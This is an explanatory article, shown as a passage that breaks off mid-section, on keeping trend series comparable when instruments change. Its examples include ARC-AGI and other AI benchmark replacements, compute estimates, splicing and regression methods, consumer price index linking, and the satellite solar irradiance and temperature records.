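# Keeping compute and capability trend series comparable when measuring hardware or test suites change

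## Why a change of instrument can look like a change in the trend

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence with long records of how much arithmetic goes into training the largest models, how fast the chips run, and how well the finished models do on tests. Hardly any of these records was made with one instrument throughout. Chip makers change the number format in which they rate speed, and people write harder tests once models outgrow the old ones. Drawing one line through the record means joining the pieces, and a bad join can make the line show a jump or slowdown that never happened.

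The ARC-AGI tests are a clear case. François Chollet published the first in 2019. It consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI's o3 system scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% in a run with 172 times as much compute. In March 2025 the foundation replaced the puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and estimated that the 75.7% version of o3 would score about 4% on it (ARC Prize, 2025). Within a year scores had climbed back, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reported a verified 77.1% for the model of that name. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions instead of puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% on it (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

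A chart of these scores against the date rises to 76%, falls to 4%, climbs to 77% and falls to almost zero. Both falls occurred because the test changed, and no model got worse. In September 2026, about six months after the third test was released, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Series, instruments and breaks

A *series* is a set of repeated measurements of one quantity over time, which people read as a trend. The *instrument* is whatever produces the measurements, such as a satellite sensor, a chip's rated speed, a benchmark (a set of test questions with a scoring rule), or a suite of tasks together with the conditions under which models attempt them. A *break* is a date at which the series shifts because the instrument changed rather than the models or machines.

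The *overlap* is the set of things measured with both the old and the new instrument, such as the handful of systems with scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. To *splice* two series is to join them with a correction estimated from their overlap. An *anchor* is a question, model or machine that stays fixed so that two scales can be aligned. In 2025, some of the old ARC puzzles carried over into the new set and served as anchors, and ARC Prize based its 4% estimate for o3 on them.

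Instruments also change without anyone replacing them. The JCGM vocabulary, the international dictionary of measurement terms, defines *instrumental drift* as a "continuous or incremental change over time in indication" that comes from the instrument and not from the quantity being measured. Drift in an anchor is just as damaging. Test questions can leak into the data on which later models train, and scores then rise faster than ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company dropped this well-known programming test because gains on it increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The ARC-AGI puzzles may have drifted too. While checking Google's Gemini 3, ARC Prize's testers noticed that the model's reasoning used the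 puzzles' own number code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

A series can also break while its name stays the same. In February 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, upgraded the software and token limits with which it runs SWE-bench Verified. Scores improved significantly, and the default graph on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now leaves out results from before the upgrade. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes an "Intelligence Index" that averages several tests, and a score on it means little without the version number because the tests change. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced three tests. Version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) then upgraded three tests, removed one and reweighted the rest, and version 4.3 replaced another.

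National statistical offices have the same problem with their surveys. They prefer to keep a survey's method unchanged for as long as possible. *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2020) treats occasional redesigns as inevitable and stresses that the office must then quantify their effect.

### Compute, scores and the curve between ability and score

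Most AI trend lines track either training compute or capability, and the two behave differently when the measuring instrument changes. *Training compute* is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute has a true zero and no ceiling, so it makes sense to say that one model took twice as much as another.

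Quantities like this grow by multiplication, so researchers plot them on a *log scale*, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. Steady growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The rate can also be given as a *doubling time*, which is 12 × ln 2 / ln g months for a quantity that grows by a factor of g each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

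Scores on benchmarks and task suites are harder to handle. A percentage cannot leave the range from 0 to 100, and a gain from 50% to 55% need not represent the same improvement as a gain from 93% to 98%. The usual model is an S-shaped, or *logistic*, curve. In the version that Epoch AI fits to its data,

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is a slope that reflects how widely the test's questions vary in difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Models far below that level score close to zero (or close to 25% on a four-option test, where they can guess), and models far above it score close to 100%.

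Three mathematics tests in Epoch AI's data cover different ranges of ability. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems and 27% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which go up to research level. Neither GSM8K nor FrontierMath could have usefully measured both models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which leaves little room to measure further gains there.

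A test is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Under the formula, a small gain in ability moves the score by α × p × (1 − p) times that gain, where p is the current score. That multiplier is 0.25α at a score of 50% and about 0.015α at 98.5%, which is about seventeen times smaller. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten releases between June and November 2026 that tie at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Seven of the ten also have scores on ARC-AGI-3, which range from 35% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 100% for GPT-6.2.

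Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so any series of scores that runs longer has to switch benchmarks at least once. The logistic curve is a simplification, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because it reduces everything a model can do to one number. It still explains most of the problems that arise when one test replaces another.

### Three kinds of break

A *change of unit* multiplies every reading by the same factor. Suppose a quantity doubles yearly and reads 100, 200, 400 and 800 over four years. If the unit is halved in year three, the published figures become 100, 200, 800 and 1,600. On a log scale, these figures form two parallel lines with a step between them. Each line still shows the correct growth rate, but measuring from the first point to the last gives sixteenfold growth in three years, or about 2.5 times a year instead of 2. One reading in both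 units is enough to correct the series. Year three was 400 in the old unit and 800 in the new, so halving every figure from year three onward puts the whole series in the old unit. Compute figures can differ in the same way because chips can do a multiplication and an addition in one fused step, which some people count as one operation and others as two.

A *change in response* is a change in how much the reading moves when the quantity moves, so the correction depends on the level. In the invented example below, ability rises by one unit every year. Both tests have a slope α of 1, but the old test has a difficulty of 2 and the new test has a difficulty of 5.

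| Year | Ability | Old test | New test | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26.9% | 1.8% | 25.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 4.7% | 45.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 73.1% | 11.9% | 61.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 61.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 95.3% | 50.0% | 45.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 25.1 |

If the testers switch in year four, the yearly gains are 23, 23 and 15 points on the old test, then 23 and 23 on the new one. Progress seems to slow down and then pick up again, although ability rose at the same pace throughout. Adding the year-four gap of 61.2 points to the later scores removes the sudden drop between the two tests, but it leaves the false change of slope and produces an impossible score of 111% in year five.

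If the logistic curve holds, inverting it makes the scores comparable. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), turns a score back into α × (C − D), and on that scale the two tests in the table differ by exactly 3 in every year. When the tests have different slopes, the correction needs a scaling factor as well as a shift.

ARC Prize's 2025 figures provide a real-world test of this. Between the first test and the second, o3's score fell from 75.7% to 4%, o1-pro's from about 50% to 1%, the 2024 competition winner's from 53.5% to 3%, and DeepSeek r1's from 15.8% to 0.3%. These falls range from 18-fold to 53-fold, so no single factor converts scores on one test to scores on the other. In log-odds, the falls range from 3.6 to 4.6, which is much closer to a constant. This result is rough because two of the second-test scores are estimates and 1% of a 120-puzzle test is about one puzzle. Two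 other systems can't be compared this way because they scored zero on the second test, and zero has no finite log-odds.

The average member of ARC Prize's human test panels, however, scored 64.2% on the first test and 60% on the second, a drop of only 0.2 in log-odds. A correction estimated from AI systems would be very inaccurate for people, so the second test cannot just be a harder version of the first.

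Test conditions can also change the response, even when every question stays the same. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries information from one turn to the next. With a standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, the model scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%. The correction from the first harness to the second is therefore about 80 points at low effort and 36 at maximum effort. The headline rise from under 1% in March to 99.9% in September is also partly due to the harness, not only the model.

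The last kind is a *change in the thing measured*, and no correction restores the old quantity. The first two ARC-AGI tests count solved puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves an AI needs with a human baseline. For each level, it divides the baseline by the AI's number of moves and squares the result, so an agent that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, an agent that finishes every level in twice the baseline number of moves scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. The first agent solved more levels but has the lower score, and nobody can calculate from the scores alone how many levels each agent solved.

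The rankings of real models can flip in the same way. GPT-5.6 beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-1 (97.5% to 96.5%) and ARC-AGI-2 (92.5% to 83.9%), but on ARC-AGI-3 it scores 7.78% to Sonnet's 72.44%. Some of that reversal may come from the harness, but a formula applied to the older scores probably could not have predicted it. An overlap between the series can show how closely the two quantities are correlated, but it is more honest to end one series and start another.

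### Who relies on the series

Forecasters extend these trend lines into the future, and AI companies use test scores to help decide what is safe to release. Epoch AI has also proposed watching a joined capability series for early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. A false change of slope in that series would wrongly suggest that this speedup had begun.

Regulators rely mostly on compute. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the number of models such a rule covers depends on the trend. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's dataset was Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch expected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. If all the compute estimates were too low by a factor of two, the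 trend would have crossed any such threshold one doubling time, or about five months, earlier than the chart shows.

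## Joining two series through a period of overlap

An analyst splices two series by estimating a correction from their overlap, applying it to one series, and adding the correction's error to the trend's error. Each step involves a choice that can change the slope of the joined line.

Suppose a laboratory has rated machines with one speed test for years and now adopts another. It runs five machines on both tests, with these invented results:

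| Machine | Old test | New test | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 | 6 | 1.60 |
| B | 20 | 29 | 9 | 1.45 |
| C | 40 | 62 | 22 | 1.55 |
| D | 80 | 118 | 38 | 1.48 |
| E | 160 | 245 | 85 | 1.53 |

The difference grows from 6 to 85, while the ratio stays close to 1.52. The laboratory can therefore multiply every old rating by 1.52 or divide every new rating by 1.52. Both choices give the same growth rate and differ only in the unit. Adding the average difference of 32 to the old ratings would be a mistake, because it would raise machine A from 10 to 42, when its rating on the new test is only 16.

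### Additive, ratio and regression splices

Write x for a reading on the old instrument and y for a reading of the same unit on the new one. The three usual corrections are:

| Splice | Estimate from the overlap | Old reading on the new scale | Right when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | d = mean of (y − x) | x + d | the gap is the same at every level |
| Ratio | r = exp(mean of (ln y − ln x)) | r × x | the gap is the same percentage at every level |
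| Regression | intercept a and slope b of a fitted line | a + b × x | the gap changes steadily with the level |

An additive splice works for readings from two thermometers with different zero points, or for log-odds scores from two tests with equal slopes. A ratio splice works for a change of unit, and is equivalent to an additive splice on a log scale.

The formula for r averages logarithms because plain averages of ratios can give contradictory results. If one machine runs twice as fast on the new test and another runs half as fast, the average of new over old is 1.25, and the average of old over new is also 1.25, so each test seems to read 25% higher than the other. The average of the logarithms is zero in both directions, so r is 1.

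Joining two series with a ratio also assumes that both instruments read zero at the same time. This assumption fails in sunspot records, which astronomers have assembled from many observers' counts over more than two centuries. An observer with a weak telescope may see no spots on a day when a colleague sees several, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. *An Assessment of Sunspot Number Data Composites over 1845-2014* (2016) reports that treating two observers' counts as proportional introduced significant errors.

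The overlap often shows which correction to use. In *How long do satellites need to overlap?* (2017), Weatherhead, Harder and colleagues compared two sunlight-measuring instruments on the same spacecraft. The differences between the readings varied less than the ratios, so the researchers judged an additive correction the better model.

A regression splice is the most flexible of the three and needs the most data, because a line through two points always fits perfectly, which leaves no way to estimate its error. *Dynamic roughening of cities driven by multiplicative noise* (2025) joins radar records from three satellites and uses a regression for one pair, which overlapped from 2007 to 2009. For the other pair, which had only one or two usable years of overlap, it estimates just a shift in the logarithms.

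### Noise in both instruments

Ordinary least-squares regression chooses the line that makes the sum of (y − a − b × x)² as small as possible. This treats the old readings as exact and puts all the error in the new ones. If the old readings are noisy too, the fitted slope comes out too flat. A unit with a very high old reading usually got there partly by luck, and the luck does not carry over to the new instrument. In a large sample,

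fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + U),

where V is the variance of the true levels among the overlapping units and U is the variance of the old instrument's errors.

If two instruments measure in the same unit, the true slope between them is 1. Suppose the true levels have a standard deviation of 2 and each instrument's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Regressing the new series on the old then gives a slope of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. An old series that rose by one unit a year rises by only 0.8 after conversion, so the joined series seems to speed up at the switch to the new instrument. If the analyst instead regresses old on new and inverts the equation, the slope is 1.25 and the joined series seems to slow down.

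The 0.8 line is still the right one for the narrower task of predicting the new reading of one more unit from the same population as the overlap. The early part of a long series usually comes from a different population with much lower levels, and there the flattened slope distorts the converted values.

Errors-in-variables regression allows for error on both axes. The commonest version, Deming regression, moves each point (x, y) to a point (X, Y) on the line and, as *A novel software for method comparison* sets out, minimises

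the sum of (x − X)² + λ × (y − Y)²,

where λ is the error variance of the old instrument divided by that of the new one. When the two are equally noisy, λ is 1 and the method minimises the perpendicular distances to the line. In the example it recovers the true slope of 1, and it gives the same line whichever instrument is on the horizontal axis. Clinical laboratories, which have to recalibrate for every new batch of reagent, use this kind of regression as standard, according to *Considerations for Performing Level-2 Centiloid Transformations for Amyloid PET SUVR values*.

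However, λ has to be obtained separately, normally by measuring the same units several times with each instrument. *Pairwise Agreement Among Field-Based Body-Fat Estimation Methods in Physically Active Adults* had no repeat measurements, so it tried five values of λ from 0.25 to 4 and treated the results only as a check on its assumptions. Over that range, the slope in the example would run from 0.87 to 1.15, which is narrower than 0.8 to 1.25 but still wide enough to distort a trend.

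### The standard error of a splice

Suppose n units overlap and the correction is additive, or a ratio taken in logarithms. Each unit gives one difference. If the differences scatter independently around the true offset with variance σ², their sum has variance nσ². The mean is the sum divided by n, so its variance is nσ²/n² = σ²/n, and

standard error of the splice = σ / √n.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many units. For the five machines above, the logarithms of the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.039, which gives a standard error of 0.018, or about 1.8%. With so few units, the 95% range extends about 2.8 standard errors either side instead of the usual 1.96, so the factor of 1.52 has an uncertainty of about ±5%.

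A regression splice is less certain away from the middle of the overlap. Its standard error for a reading x is

σ × √(1/n + (x − m)² / S),

where m is the mean old reading in the overlap and S is the sum of the squared deviations from that mean. With nine units, the error is σ/3 at the centre, but it is about three times as large for a reading three standard deviations away. Early records tend to lie far from the overlap, so this matters most for the oldest part of the series.

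Both formulas treat every unit as independent evidence, but real differences are often correlated. For monthly data in which each difference has correlation φ with the one before, Weatherhead and colleagues multiply the standard error by √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)). In their solar data, this nearly doubled the standard error, from 2.7 to 5.2 hundred-thousandths of a watt per square metre per nanometre. Differences for AI models from one family are probably correlated too, because the models share training data and methods. If the deviations of ten models all correlate with one another at 0.5, the ten models provide about as much information about the offset as two independent ones.

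Long series need several splices. To put the first segment on the scale of the last, the analyst adds up all the corrections in between, which also combines their errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so k splices with a standard error of s each give a total standard error of s × √k. Five splices with a standard error of 0.10 in natural logarithms give a total of 0.22, which is a factor of about 1.25. The error grows faster if the same flawed method biases every splice in the same direction. Five biases of 0.10 add up to 0.50, a factor of about 1.65.

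Some solar physicists think this happened to the sunspot record. *Tests of sunspot number sequences* (2015) examines a version that Leif Svalgaard and Kenneth Schatten built by passing the calibration back from one observer to the next. It cites evidence that this version is too high as late as the solar cycle that began in 1933, and that the excess grows further back in time, mostly in steps, which suggests that the regressions used to join the observers' records caused it. *A New Calibrated Sunspot Group Series Since 1749* (2015) avoids the chain by calibrating each observer separately against one fixed set of reference conditions, so an error in one observer's calibration doesn't affect the others. This works only if the reference is equally valid for every period.

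### From splice error to trend error

An error in a splice leaves a false step in the series, which changes the slope of a trend line fitted across it. The size of the change follows from the formula for the least-squares slope, the covariance of the readings with time divided by the variance of time.

Take a record of length T with many evenly spaced readings, and let every reading after time fT be too high by d. Times spread evenly from 0 to T have a mean of T/2 and a variance of T²/12. The false step adds nothing before fT and d after it, so its mean is d(1 − f). The mean of time multiplied by the step is dT(1 − f²)/2. The covariance is therefore

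dT(1 − f²)/2 − (T/2) × d(1 − f) = dT × f(1 − f)/2.

Dividing by T²/12 gives

slope bias = 6f(1 − f) × d / T.

The bias is largest when the join falls in the middle of the record, where it equals 1.5 × d/T. Comparing only the first and last readings would give an error of d/T, so fitting a line makes the error from a central join 50% larger. With the join a tenth of the way from either end, the bias falls to 0.54 × d/T. Geodesists find the same dependence on position when they use GPS stations to track ground movement. Gazeaux points out in *Detecting offsets in GPS time series* that an unnoticed equipment change can distort the estimated velocity.

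A quantity that doubles every 7 months has a true slope of 12/7 = 1.71 doublings a year. Suppose the record covers four years and a splice in the middle makes the later half too high by a factor of 1.5, a step of log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 doublings. This raises the fitted slope by 1.5 × 0.585/4 = 0.22 doublings a year, to 1.93, so the doubling time appears to be 6.2 months. If the later half is too low by the same factor, the doubling time appears to be 8.0 months.

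The same error biases the estimated growth rate more over a shorter record. In a two-year window centred on the join, the bias is twice as large, at 0.44 doublings a year, and the apparent doubling time drops to 5.6 months. An analyst who compared that window with an earlier one would see growth speed up, even though only the instrument had changed.

The formula also converts the splice's standard error into uncertainty about the trend. If nine models overlap and their differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, the splice has a standard error of 0.2 doublings. In the middle of a four-year record, that contributes a standard error of 0.075 doublings a year to the trend. If scatter around the trend line contributes 0.05, the total is √(0.075² + 0.05²) = 0.09, with most of the uncertainty coming from the splice. With several independent splices, the analyst calculates this term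 for each and adds the squares.

Sometimes the two series don't overlap. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that joining them by shifting the new series until its first few years have the same average as the last few years of the old one forces the trend around the join to be close to zero. In a twenty-year record with two joins, matching three years on each side of each join would flatten twelve years of the record.

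A safer method is to fit the trend and an unknown step at the same time. A step and a slope look alike in a short record, so fitting both makes the slope less certain. Its standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 3f(1 − f)), where f is the fraction of the record before the join. For a join in the middle, the factor is 2. An analyst who removes the step first and then fits the slope will get too small a slope, because the estimated step includes part of the trend.

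### How price statisticians link indices

Statistical offices have a lot of practice at joining series, because a consumer price index has to stay comparable over time while what people buy keeps changing. The international guidance is the *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), which the International Monetary Fund produced with five other organisations, including the World Bank and Eurostat.

When one product replaces another, the usual approach is the *overlap method*. In an example from the IMF's *Missing Prices and Quality Adjustment*, a draft chapter for the manual, an old model costs 25 in January and 28 in February, and then disappears. Its replacement costs 30 in February and 35 in March. The price change from January to March is

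(28/25) × (35/30) = 1.307,

or a rise of 30.7%. Comparing 35 directly with 25 would give 40%. The overlap method attributes the rest to quality, on the assumption that the replacement cost 30/28 as much in February because it was that much better.

This result depends on February being a normal month. If the shop had been clearing out the old model at 21, the same formula would have given (21/25) × (35/30) = 0.98, a fall of 2%. Later prices cannot correct the error, because the February ratio stays in the index for as long as the index runs. The draft warns that price collectors tend to keep pricing an item until the end of its life, when its price is least typical.

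Offices also replace the whole basket every few years and link the new index to the old one. If the old index stands at 119.88 when the new one starts at 100, multiplying the new figures by 1.1988 continues the old scale, and multiplying the old figures by 0.8341 converts them to the new one. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* recommends an overlap of a full year. In a single month, some seasonal products are missing or unusually expensive, and linking on that month alone would permanently distort the combined series.

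One of its worked examples shows how much the choice of join can affect annual inflation. The old and new indices both average 100 over 2017, but by December the old one is at 101.0 and the new one at 100.8. If the office keeps the old index for 2017 and links the new one to it in December, annual inflation in January 2018 is 3.5%. If it uses the new index for 2017 as well, inflation is 3.2%. By December 2018 both methods give 3.7%, because both months being compared then fall on the same side of the join.

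### Chained indices and chain drift

A *chained index* makes a new link every month by comparing each month only with the one before, and multiplies the results together. Neighbouring months have more products in common than distant ones, which is an advantage when price quotes disappear often. *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* (Diewert, 2021) reports that in many economies 2 or 3% of them disappear every month. The danger is *chain drift*, in which the index fails to return to its starting level after prices have returned to theirs.

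Two products are enough to produce it. Both cost 1 in the first month. The price of fish doubles in the second month and falls back in the third, while bread stays at 1.

| Month | Fish | Bread | Average of the two price ratios | Chained index | Geometric mean of the ratios | Chained index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 | 150 | √(2 × 1) = 1.414 | 141.4 |
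| 3 | 1 | 1 | (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 | 112.5 | √(0.5 × 1) = 0.707 | 100 |

With the plain average, a price that rises and then falls back shows up as 12.5% inflation, and every further bounce would add another 12.5%. This error has the same cause as the one that made each speed test seem to read 25% higher than the other, and geometric means avoid it. In a longer example in the IMF's *Calculating Consumer Price Indices in Practice*, seven prices vary for several months and then return exactly to their starting values. The chained index of plain averages ends at 106.7, and the geometric one ends at 100.

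Even with better averaging, an index that weights products by how much people buy can still drift. Diewert gives an example in which a product goes on sale at half price and purchases jump from 10 units to 5,000. When the price recovers, shoppers have stocked up and buy only 1. A chained index that weights each link by the previous period's purchases gives the price fall a small weight and the recovery a very large one, so it ends at 1.87 instead of returning to 1. The Fisher index, which averages the results from old and new weights, ends much closer, at 0.979, but a loss of about 2% per sale would soon accumulate.

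Chaining causes little drift when prices and quantities change smoothly. Cage's *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index* tested the official US chained index on data from 1999 to 2017 and found little drift.

One remedy is to compare every month with a fixed base month, although fewer products match as time passes. Another is a *multilateral index*, which estimates the price levels of many months together, much as a joint fit of test scores estimates all abilities and difficulties at once. The index has to be recalculated when a new month arrives, which can change the results for earlier months. Diewert (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, calls the task of connecting the new results to the old ones the extension problem. Offices can handle it by recalculating over a moving window of months and splicing each window to the previous one. In the earlier chapter,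 Diewert judges that averaging the links over all the months two windows share is probably the safest choice. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025), who compared the leading methods on eight years of data for 178 product categories, note that none is universally accepted.

### What makes an overlap good

Comparing the trends of two series takes a longer overlap than matching their levels. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that about 5 months of overlap between their two solar instruments would fix the offset to within 1%, but that detecting a relative drift of 0.1% a year would take 2.5 years. They suggest keeping the standard error of any drift below half the trend that the record is meant to detect. This requirement is loose for a series that grows several-fold a year, but strict if the record is meant to detect a slight change in the growth rate.

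The range of values covered by the overlap matters as much as its length. *Comprehensive Agreement Analysis of Colorimetric and Turbidimetric Total Protein Assays* compared two laboratory methods on 161 samples of spinal fluid and found no significant bias overall, but among the 97 samples in the normal range, the methods differed significantly in both slope and intercept. A correction estimated from all the samples would have seemed sound but been wrong for most of them. For AI tests, the usable range can be very narrow, because saturated or near-zero scores provide little information about how two scales correspond.

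The overlapping units should also resemble the units to be corrected, unlike the AI systems and human panels that took the ARC-AGI tests. Selection can bias an overlap even within one population. Testers often run a new benchmark only on the models that did best on the old one, and some of those models were lucky. With the noise levels in the regression example, models that score 5 points above the mean on the old test have true scores that average only 4 points above it, so the new test looks harder than it is.

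Both instruments should be stable while they overlap. If one drifts relative to the other, the estimated offset depends on which months the analyst uses. If both drift together, the overlap won't show it, and the joined series will be wrong. Instruments tend to be least reliable just before they are replaced, when a sensor has aged, a product is on clearance, or a benchmark has saturated. Starting the new instrument while the old one still works well costs more, but it gives a better splice than a hurried comparison at the end.

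An overlap, even a long and stable one, shows only how two series relate during that period. *Empirical rather than simulated spectral band adjustment of MODIS to Sentinel-3 OLCI* (2026) used six years of overlapping observations of European vegetation from two satellite sensors. It cautions that applying the correction to earlier years assumes the same relationship held then, and it recommends checking the continuity of the joined record separately from the agreement during the overlap. One way to check continuity is to compare the joined series with a third record made with the same instrument before and after the break.

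## Two satellite records whose trends depend on the join

Since the late 1970s, satellites have measured the brightness of the Sun and the temperature of the lower atmosphere. No instrument lasted long enough to cover either record, so several teams joined data from different instruments. They used much the same readings but got different trends, and in both records most of the disagreement comes from a short stretch in the middle.

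### The gap in the solar record

*Total solar irradiance* is the power of sunlight per square metre above the atmosphere, at Earth's average distance from the Sun. It varies by about 0.1% over the Sun's eleven-year activity cycle, so scientists look for a long-term trend by comparing one minimum of the cycle with the next.

The best early readings came from ACRIM1 (1980 to 1989) and ACRIM2 (1991 to 2001), which carried spare sensors for checking how much the main one had degraded. The two were meant to overlap, but the *Challenger* disaster delayed ACRIM2, and no ACRIM instrument was working between July 1989 and October 1991.

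Two weaker instruments, on the satellites Nimbus-7 and ERBS, covered the gap. Neither could check its own sensor for wear, and their readings moved in opposite directions, as Scafetta and Willson (2014), in *ACRIM total solar irradiance satellite composite validation versus TSI proxy models*, report:

| | Nimbus-7 | ERBS |
|---|---|---|
| Usual observing time | 5 minutes per orbit, three days in four | 5 minutes every 14 days |
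| Trend during the gap (W/m² per year) | +0.27 ± 0.04 | −0.27 ± 0.15 |

Willson and Mordvinov (2003), in *Secular total solar irradiance trend during solar cycles 21–23*, bridged the gap with the published Nimbus-7 readings. In their ACRIM composite, irradiance rose by 0.05% per decade between the minima of 1986 and 1996. Later papers put the rise at 0.037%, or about 0.5 W/m². The rival PMOD composite, from an observatory in Davos, Switzerland, lowers the Nimbus-7 readings to agree with ERBS. Its values at the two minima differ by less than 0.06 W/m².

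The case for lowering the Nimbus-7 readings rests on an event in September 1989. Krivova, Solanki and Wenzler (2009), in *ACRIM-gap and total solar irradiance revisited*, explain that the instrument was off for several days and apparently read about 0.4 W/m² higher when it came back on. There are also signs of a second increase of similar size. PMOD's correction grows to about 0.86 W/m² during the gap.

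The ACRIM team replies that the instrument's own calibrations before and after the shutdown showed no change in sensitivity. Scafetta and Willson also question the timing. The difference between the two instruments averaged 6.26 W/m² from January to September 1989 and was still 6.23 W/m² in October and early November. It then averaged 6.74 W/m² from late November onwards, so the change seems to have come weeks after the shutdown. However, only three readings support this, because ERBS observed so rarely.

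Scafetta and Willson think ERBS was the faulty instrument. Strong ultraviolet light near a solar maximum can quickly degrade a sensor not previously exposed to it, and this was the first maximum for ERBS but the second for Nimbus-7. The Sun's magnetic field also strengthened during the gap, and a stronger field usually accompanies higher irradiance. But they acknowledge that other indicators, including the sunspot number, show no consistent rise.

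*Empirical analysis of the solar contribution to global mean air surface temperature* (2009) built three composites, one based on Nimbus-7, one based on ERBS and one averaging the two. The estimated change between the minima was 0.3 ± 0.4 W/m², a range that includes both teams' results.

### Bridging the gap with a model

Scafetta and Willson had tried to settle the matter in 2009 by bridging the gap with a model that reconstructs irradiance from sunspot numbers, and found a rise of 0.45 W/m². Krivova and Solanki, who had helped to build that model, objected that it is least accurate over periods of several months to years, which is the length of the gap. With Wenzler, they repeated the procedure with the same one-year overlap at each end but used a model based on direct measurements of the Sun's magnetic field. They found a fall of 0.38 W/m² even with the model tuned to fit the ACRIM composite,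 and a fall of 0.15 W/m² with it tuned to PMOD.

The fall ranged from about 0.15 to 0.7 W/m², depending on the length and dates of the overlaps. The direction stayed the same, but the range is about as wide as the disputed trend.

A later reassessment, *A Bayesian model for inferring total solar irradiance from proxies*, uses satellite readings and indirect indicators of solar activity to estimate irradiance together with each satellite's noise and drift. It finds a change of only 0.01 W/m² across the gap, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.09, which agrees with PMOD and rules out the ACRIM composite's rise. *Comparison of decadal trends among total solar irradiance composites* defends the ACRIM trend and criticises two other statistical composites, arguing that they cannot account for wear in ERBS and are too uncertain to show which team is right.

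The evidence favours PMOD, but some of it comes from outside the satellite record. Krivova and colleagues note that their model can't detect a change in irradiance with a non-magnetic cause, and Willson and Mordvinov suggested that the trend they reported might have such a cause.

### A wrong level with well-measured changes

The whole record turned out to be about 5 W/m² too high, a much larger error than the half watt the teams were arguing over. Laboratory tests showed that ACRIM3, the successor to ACRIM2, needed corrections for scattered and diffracted light. Scafetta and Willson report that these and other updates lowered its average reading from about 1,366 to about 1,361 W/m², close to the level measured by a newer instrument, SORCE/TIM. The trend in the ACRIM composite did not change.

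A constant error in an instrument's absolute level does not distort the changes it measures. The early instruments could therefore track the 0.1% variation over the solar cycle, even though Willson and Mordvinov estimated that their absolute levels were uncertain by as much as 0.3%. Joining records where they overlap preserves the accuracy of the changes, but it can't show whether the common level is right.

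### Turning microwaves into a temperature record

The second record comes from weather satellites that measure microwaves emitted by oxygen, whose intensity depends on temperature. The University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) and the company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) each turn these readings into a series for the lower troposphere, roughly the lowest seven kilometres of the atmosphere. Both have to correct for changes in the satellites' orbits and instruments.

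One problem is loss of height. As a satellite sinks, it sees the atmosphere at a different angle. For the older satellites, Mears and Wentz (2017), in *A Satellite-Derived Lower-Tropospheric Atmospheric Temperature Dataset*, combine four views from each side of the scan:

temperature = 2.0 × (T₃ + T₄) − 1.5 × (T₁ + T₂),

where T₁ and T₂ are the views nearest the horizon. Subtracting these removes much of the signal from higher up, but it also magnifies errors. If both outer views read 0.1 K too warm, the result is 0.3 K too cold. RSS therefore adjusts every view to a standard angle.

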